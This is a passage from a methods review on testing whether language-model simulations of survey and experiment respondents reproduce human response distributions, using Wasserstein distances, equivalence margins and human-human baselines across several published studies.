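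Even the eight first-round passes are based only on averages. Qwen3-14B contributed 0.50 on average, with no visible variation between its 30 runs. Qwen2.5-7B also showed no visible variation, and it passed at 0.40, at the edge of the margin. The tests treat the human averages as exact, ignoring the uncertainty in the experiments behind them.

Bin Tareaf also used the normalised Wasserstein distance for one game, in which players request between 11 and 20 points. The models' distances from the published human distribution ranged from 0.062 to 0.637. The study set no margin for this measure, so the distances rank the models but don't show whether any of them is close enough.

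### Testing whole distributions for equivalence

Statisticians worked out an equivalence test for whole distributions long before language models existed. Munk and Czado (1998), in *Nonparametric validation of similar distributions and assessment of goodness of fit*, test whether two distributions lie within a chosen distance Δ of each other. They use a trimmed version of the Wasserstein distance. The test weighs two hypotheses:

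H0: distance ≥ Δ, against H1: distance < Δ

Rejecting H0 is evidence that the distributions are similar, and the test limits how often it wrongly declares distributions similar. One application is bioequivalence, where a drug company must show that two formulations of a drug reach similar levels in patients' bodies. *A nonparametric test for similarity of marginals* (Freitag et al., 2007) extends the test to paired measurements, such as those from patients who take both formulations, and proves that the ordinary bootstrap works for this test in large samples.

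The bootstrap's failure at zero matters less here, because an equivalence test has to be accurate when the distance is near Δ, which is above zero. On a five-point scale, the bootstrap can still be inaccurate if the two CDFs are equal at a boundary between adjacent response options.

To apply the same idea to a simulated survey, the researcher calculates a 95% upper confidence limit for W1 and passes the model if this limit is below Δ. On a fixed scale, the researcher should use the untrimmed distance.

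If Δ is 0.20 on the five-point question, a perfect model would usually fail with 100 people and 100 runs, because its measured distance from the people would average 0.18 and its upper limit would rarely be below 0.20. With 1,000 of each, the measured distance would average 0.06 and a perfect model would usually pass. The uniform guess, at a distance of 0.25, would rarely pass at any sample size.

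### Is every threshold arbitrary?

Hong and colleagues prefer p-values because they consider it subjective to decide which Wasserstein distances count as large. But a significance test also has a threshold for the distance, which depends on the sample size. On the five-point question, two human samples differ significantly at a distance of about 0.62 with 30 people in each and 0.11 with 1,000. Nobody chose these thresholds to suit a purpose, and the 5% significance level behind them is a convention.

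A margin is better justified when it comes from the error that a survey's users can accept, because W1 limits the errors they care about. On a scale with steps of one, W1 is the sum of the absolute gaps between the two CDFs, so no single gap can exceed it. This means the share of people at or below any answer is wrong by at most W1. The same limit applies to the share choosing any one answer, since that error is at most the sum of two neighbouring gaps, and to the error in the average. A campaign that needs every share to be correct within 5 percentage points can set Δ at 0.05, and any model within that distance will be accurate enough. Some models farther away would also meet the requirement, so the margin is stricter than necessary.

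A human-human distance can also justify a margin if the model is meant to replace a survey whose results already vary by that much between rounds. It is a poor justification if the survey is too noisy for the decision being made.

People with different needs will choose different margins. A marketing team testing slogans can tolerate errors that would ruin an election forecast. Fixing the margin in advance prevents researchers from choosing one that their model happens to meet, but readers don't have to accept that margin. Researchers can therefore publish the upper confidence limit as well as whether the model passed. If the limit is 0.12, the model passes only for readers whose margin is above 0.12.

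## What studies with a human baseline have found

In most published comparisons, the distance between a language model's answers and people's answers is several times the distance expected between two groups of people. Where a model seems to do as well as a second group of people, the baseline usually comes from very few people or an unusual calculation. Most of the tests used models from 2024 and 2025, though one includes Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on July 24, 2026.

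### 252 simulations of the same 85 people

A researcher's choices can move a simulated sample from near the human baseline to many times farther away. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins used data from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measures how far they agree with six statements that people generally get what they deserve (belief in a just world). On the other, they rate their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans, and the score is the difference between the two ratings.

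Cummins simulated these people with nine models, the newest being GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from August 2025. The 252 configurations also differed in temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail in the prompt, and whether the model answered all the items at once, one scale at a time or one item at a time.

| Normalised W1 | Just world | Gut feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the people, average | 0.05 | 0.03 |
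| Two halves, middle 95% of splits | 0.02–0.09 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Model configurations, average | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Model configurations, middle 95% | 0.04–0.36 | 0.03–0.12 |

On the just-world scale, which runs from 6 to 36, the average model configuration was 5.7 points from the human distribution, compared with 1.5 points between halves of the human sample. On each scale, some configurations fell inside the human interval.

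The halves are a lenient standard because each has only about 42 people. Two full groups of 85 would be about 0.035 apart on the just-world scale (upper limit near 0.06) and 0.02 apart on gut feelings (upper limit near 0.035). The closest configurations would still pass on the just-world scale, and a few might pass on gut feelings. But picking the closest of 252 configurations requires the human answers, which a simulated survey is supposed to make unnecessary.

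The choice of configuration also would not have carried over to another scale, because the distances on the two scales correlated at only 0.12 across configurations.

A small distance was also a poor guide to whether a configuration ranked people correctly. The rank correlation between real and simulated scores ran from −0.24 to 0.40 on the just-world scale and from −0.29 to 0.22 on gut feelings, so some simulations tended slightly to rank people in reverse order. On the just-world scale, configurations with smaller distances ranked people somewhat better (a correlation of −0.39 between distance and ranking accuracy), possibly because the amount of demographic detail affected both distance and ranking accuracy. On gut feelings, distance and ranking accuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.04).

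The correlation between the two scales was even harder to reproduce. It was 0.26 among the people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations. In one configuration of GPT-3.5, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 changed it from 0.24 to −0.18. Chance explains some of this variation, since correlations from two samples of 85 differ by about 0.12 on average, but the range was just as wide among the 31 configurations run at temperature zero. The size of the error in this correlation was almost unrelated to Wasserstein distance, correlating at −0.13 with distance on the just-world scale and 0.07 with distance on the gut-feelings scale.

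Responses from half of the people were a weak baseline for this correlation, and one model configuration outperformed it in 89% of the splits. That configuration used GPT-5 nano with no demographic information, so it can't have represented these particular people.

The problem extends beyond these two scales. When Cummins reran part of a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues in 66 configurations, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

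### The right effect from the wrong answers

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, used an American survey experiment from May 2024. In it, 843 people rated their support, from 1 to 4, for affordable housing 2 miles from their home and an eighth of a mile from it. Average support was 0.465 points lower for the nearer site, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters.

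Eight small open models, all from 2024 or early 2025, answered the same questions 720 times each. The prompts described a Democrat, a Republican or an independent who rented, had a mortgage or owned a home outright.

Before the analysis, the researchers set an equivalence margin of 0.20 points for the gap between a model's owner-renter difference and the human one. Only Qwen 2.5 14B met it. Its owner-renter difference was −0.242, compared with −0.285 for people, and the 90% confidence interval for the gap ran from −0.06 to 0.14. A model that treated owners and renters alike would have failed, because its gap would have been 0.285 points.

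Across 18 combinations of party, housing and distance from home, the Wasserstein distance (W1) between Qwen's response distributions and people's averaged 0.721 steps, compared with 0.147 between two human samples. The Qwen-human distance was larger than the human-human distance in all 18 combinations.

To build that baseline, Cai and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of samples from the observed human answers for each combination. One sample in each pair was the size of the human group (57 to 157 people) and the other was the size of the model's (80 runs). These sizes match the real comparison, which they rarely do when the human sample is split in half. The baseline includes only sampling noise, and a repeat survey would differ from the original by more than that. But for Qwen's distance to be no larger than the distance between two human surveys, the surveys would have to be about 0.7 steps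 apart on a scale three steps wide, which is hard to believe if both were done competently.

Part of the distance comes from the design, because the models received only a respondent's party and housing, while the people in each group also differed in age, income, neighbourhood and much else. Within each group, the typical variance of Qwen's answers was a tenth of the people's, and three other models gave the same answer in every run for at least half of the groups. Fuller descriptions would probably have made the simulated answers more varied.

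Qwen's match on the main effect was also partly luck, because its errors among Republicans and independents partly cancelled. The difference between owners and renters was −0.335 for people and −0.044 for Qwen among Republicans, and −0.326 for people and −0.500 for Qwen among independents. The published figures also imply that Qwen's difference was about −0.06 when it rated the nearer site first and −0.43 when it rated the farther site first, while the order had no clear effect on people. Similarly, models in the conjoint experiments matched each attribute separately but usually failed on whole profiles.

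Ranking the eight models by W1 would not have identified the one with the right effect. Qwen 2.5 7B had the smallest W1, 0.698, but its support hardly changed with distance from home and was nearly the same for owners and renters.

### Fine-tuning and a generous baseline

Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned two models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on people's answers in American social-science experiments. Their dataset has 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. In the hardest test, the models were trained on 170 experiments and predicted the answers in the other 40. In easier tests, the models were also trained on other conditions or questions from the same experiments.

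| Normalised W1 | New experiments | New conditions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no fine-tuning | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3 8B, best fine-tuned version | 0.153 | 0.063 | 0.114 |
| Uniform guess | 0.203 | 0.180 | 0.165 |
| Published bootstrap baseline | 0.125 | 0.090 | 0.086 |

Without fine-tuning, Llama's response distribution was farther from the human distribution than a uniform guess was in every test. Fine-tuning brought it closer than the uniform guess. On new experiments, fine-tuned Qwen had a Wasserstein distance of 0.151, slightly better than fine-tuned Llama, while GPT-4o without fine-tuning was at 0.174.

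The published human-human baseline is much too lenient for experiments with about 335 people per condition, where two human groups would be at most about 0.03 apart. With 0.03 as the baseline, Qwen closed about 30% of the gap between a uniform guess and people, and Llama's distance of 0.063 on new conditions is about twice that of a second human group. With the published baseline, Qwen closed two thirds of the gap, and Llama was closer to people on new conditions than another human sample would be. The improvement over the untrained models doesn't depend on the baseline, and it is large for new conditions.

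Fine-tuning to match response distributions made predictions about individuals slightly worse. Qwen's accuracy, which gives partial credit for near misses, fell from 72.9% to 69.5% on new experiments. This trade-off is expected because a typical answer is the safest guess when we know little about a person, but a sample of such guesses varies too little. Another training method, which taught the models to prefer a person's real answer to somebody else's, raised Qwen's accuracy to 74.0% but left its Wasserstein distance at 0.181.

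### Twenty models on games and surveys

In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models with people on nine tasks that produce a response distribution. Fourteen of the models are general-purpose, and other researchers had trained the remaining six on human behaviour. The human data come from online economic games and a 50-item personality questionnaire. For a baseline, they resampled the human answers 1,000 times and averaged the distance between each resample and the original data.

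| What the model predicts | Baseline | Closest model | Its W1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move in a game | 2.0 | Socrates Llama 8B | 16.3 | 8.2 |
| Next move, from earlier rounds | 1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| First move, from other games | 1.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Survey answer, from demographics | 0.26 | Centaur 70B | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| Survey answer, from earlier answers | 0.25 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.43 | 1.7 |
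| Survey answer, from the other 49 | 0.26 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.34 | 1.3 |
| Personality score, from demographics | 0.65 | Centaur 70B | 3.23 | 5.0 |
| Personality score, from other scores | 0.65 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.60 | 5.5 |
| Age, from personality | 0.42 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.67 | 4.0 |

Game distances are on a 0–100 scale, survey distances are in steps on a five-point scale, and age distances are in years. On average across tasks, the distance between the closest model's responses and human responses was 4.6 times the human-human baseline, but the ratio was much lower for survey answers than for anything else.

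Sample size explains much of this. Each survey task has 1,000 answers to 50 items, or about 20 per item, while the games have at least 200 answers each. For 20 answers spread like those in the running example, the noise formula gives a baseline of 0.29, close to the published 0.26. A second group of 20 people would be about 0.37 away from the first.

By that standard, Claude Opus 5 matched people when it predicted a person's missing answer from their other 49 answers. But it got only 49% of the individual answers right, and 20 answers per item are too few to detect a moderate error in the distribution. The behavioural-profile study had the same weakness in its public-goods games.

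The evidence from the games is much stronger. Two groups of 200 people would be about 2.8 apart on first moves, while the closest model was 16.3 away from the human responses. In a game where the player decides how much of $100 to give a stranger, 11 models had exactly the same distance, 25.8, which suggests that they all gave the same amount every time. These prompts didn't describe the player, which probably contributed.

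Claude Opus 5's standard deviation averaged 53% of the human one across the nine tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 70%, both in line with the decomposition studies. Centaur 70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, reached 93%. However, its averages were farther from the human averages than Opus 5's were (0.38 human standard deviations, compared with 0.26), and it ranked 18th of the 20 models at predicting individuals.

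Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned their Socrates models on survey experiments. The Llama version was the closest to people of all 20 models on first moves, but the farthest, at 10.38, when it predicted personality scores from demographics. The training therefore helped on some new tasks and not on others. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on other people's answers to the same questionnaire and nearly all the same games, performance on the distributions improved by 46% to 63%, and predictions about individuals improved by 4% to 12%.

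### Where a model matched the split-half baseline

Wong and colleagues report one of the few clear matches with a human-human baseline, using a system that combines a language model with a program. Given a story about a sports tournament, Llama 3.1 70B (2024) writes a short program that represents how an athlete's strength and effort affect the results. A standard algorithm then runs the program to find which strengths and efforts fit the results in the story. The researchers compared this system with the same language model answering directly or after written reasoning.

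In all three experiments, the system's answers were about as far from people's answers as two random halves of the participants' answers were from each other. The language model alone generally gave answers that were farther from people's. The difference was greatest when other participants had added a surprising detail to the story, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle. For the biathlon stories, the language model alone did about as well as the system.

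This match is less impressive because each half had only 10 to 13 people. The program also supplied 500 or 1,000 draws for each simulated participant, while the language model supplied five answers, so the system had less sampling noise than either the language model or a human half. The researchers' plots still show a difference in shape, with people's ratings bunched around a few values and the system's spread more smoothly. A stricter baseline might have revealed this difference.

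The more useful result is the comparison between the system and the language model, which doesn't depend on the split halves. When the language model overreacted to a single surprising win or loss, the system usually still took the earlier results into account. The researchers didn't test the reasoning models available at the time, which they expected to do better.

### Sampled answers and stated percentages

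Most of the distances above come from repeated or persona-based sampling. Huang and colleagues also asked the models to state what percentage of people would give each answer, and most general-purpose models' distributions were closer to the human ones with this method. The table compares Claude Opus 5 with Centaur 70B.

| W1 from people | Opus 5, sampled | Opus 5, stated | Centaur, sampled | Centaur, stated |
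|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move in a game | 26.7 | 8.9 | 16.9 | 32.3 |
| Survey answer, from demographics | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Survey answer, from the other 49 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Personality score, from demographics | 4.96 | 1.25 | 3.23 | 5.24 |
| Age, from personality | 3.70 | 5.90 | 5.18 | 15.73 |

Having Opus 5 state the percentage of people who would give each response, instead of sampling individual answers, cut the distance by two thirds on first moves and by half on survey answers predicted from demographics. Stated percentages did worse on two other tasks, perhaps because the sampled version had used each person's other answers or personality scores. Centaur did worse with stated percentages on every task. It was trained to answer as a participant would, and evidently did not learn to describe participants as a group.

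Stated percentages also have the advantage of no sampling noise. With 20 people per item, this would lower a perfect model's distance by about 0.11, too little to explain Opus 5's improvement from 0.73 to 0.36. In the games, which had at least 200 people each, the advantage is negligible.

Dillion and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with moral judgements. In their 2026 study, 727 Americans rated the 144 scenarios, and four models from 2023 to 2025 produced response distributions in several ways. Repeated sampling was consistently among the worst. The best alternative depended on the model:

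- **GPT-5** did best with stated percentages, either alone or averaged with a bell curve built from its estimates of the mean and standard deviation.
- **GPT-3.5** did poorly with stated percentages and best with the bell curve.
- **Qwen3 32B** returned usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and it too did better when it estimated the mean and spread.

When the researchers kept only the scenarios where every method worked, direct estimates still generally beat sampling, though the W1 results for Qwen were mixed.

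For repeated sampling, the model gave its own rating of each scenario's morality, while the other prompts asked how people would rate it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking about people rather than from the response format. The study's split-half comparison covers only average ratings, so the distances show which method comes closest to the human distribution, but not whether it comes as close as a second group of people would.

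Asking a model to explain its choice can also change the distribution. In the housing study, three models answered the same prompts with a choice alone, a choice followed by an explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. When the explanation came first, 21% of Qwen 2.5 14B's choices differed from the choice-only version, as did 30% of Phi-4's and 35% of Gemma 3's. When the explanation came after the choice, the figures were 4%, 21% and 1%. A later explanation can't have influenced the choice, so these figures roughly measure how much answers change between runs. The effect is therefore clear for Qwen and Gemma, but most of the change for Phi-4 could be ordinary variation.

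### A lookup table as the baseline

Researchers who already have human answers can also test whether a model adds anything to them. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on 10 questions from an American survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. Each model received a respondent's demographics and gave either one answer or a percentage for every option. The baseline was a table of the most common answer among other people with the same demographics.

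No model was more accurate than the table. The best models matched it on the American questions, but all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate on the World Values Survey. Percentages didn't solve the problem, because the models gave the respondent's real answer a lower probability than the human data did.

This comparison is demanding because the table uses thousands of human answers to the same questions the model has to predict, and nobody has those for a new survey. It shows that these models are a poor substitute for existing data, but not whether they beat guesswork when there are no data.

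The models' answers also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Chen and colleagues found that a hypothetical company using the simulated answers to choose which group of customers to target would have picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

Pooling all groups before computing the Wasserstein distance can hide this error, and Chen and colleagues found that the models reproduced overall distributions reasonably well.

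### Where the results agree and conflict

The published ratios of model distance to human-human distance differ widely, partly because the studies built their baselines differently. The last column below gives a new estimate of each ratio, using the distance expected between two human groups that are each the size of the full sample.

| Comparison | People per group | Published ratio | Ratio with full-size groups |
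|---|---|---|---|
| Just-world beliefs, average configuration | 85 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Gut feelings, average configuration | 85 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Affordable housing, Qwen 2.5 14B | about 94 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| New experiments, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B | about 335 | 1.2 | about 5 or more |
| New conditions, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | about 335 | 0.7 | about 2 or more |
| First moves in games, Socrates Llama 8B | 200 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
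| Survey answer from the other 49, Claude Opus 5 | about 20 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

With comparable baselines, six of the seven ratios are between about 2 and 6, and the exception has only 20 answers per item. These ratios still can't be used to rank the models, because the groups differ in size. But they resolve the apparent contradiction between a fine-tuned model that beat its human baseline and others whose distances were several times their baselines. The likelihood-judgement study, which used newly recruited raters as its baseline, is consistent with this.

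The studies seem to conflict on whether describing respondents helps. Cummins found that simulations generally ranked people better when the prompts gave extensive demographics, while Chen and colleagues found that demographics influenced the answers far too much. Both can be true if a description moves the answers in the right direction but too far. The housing study found an error in the opposite direction, with Qwen understating the difference between Republican owners and renters.

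It is also unclear whether newer models are closer to people. In BehaviorBench, when the researchers sampled answers, Claude Opus 5 was closer to people than Claude Opus 4.6 on seven of the nine tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) was farther from people than GPT-4.1 (2025) on six. When the models stated percentages instead, the newer model in each pair was closer on seven tasks. Newer models therefore seem better at describing how people's answers vary, but their own sampled answers have not consistently become more like people's.
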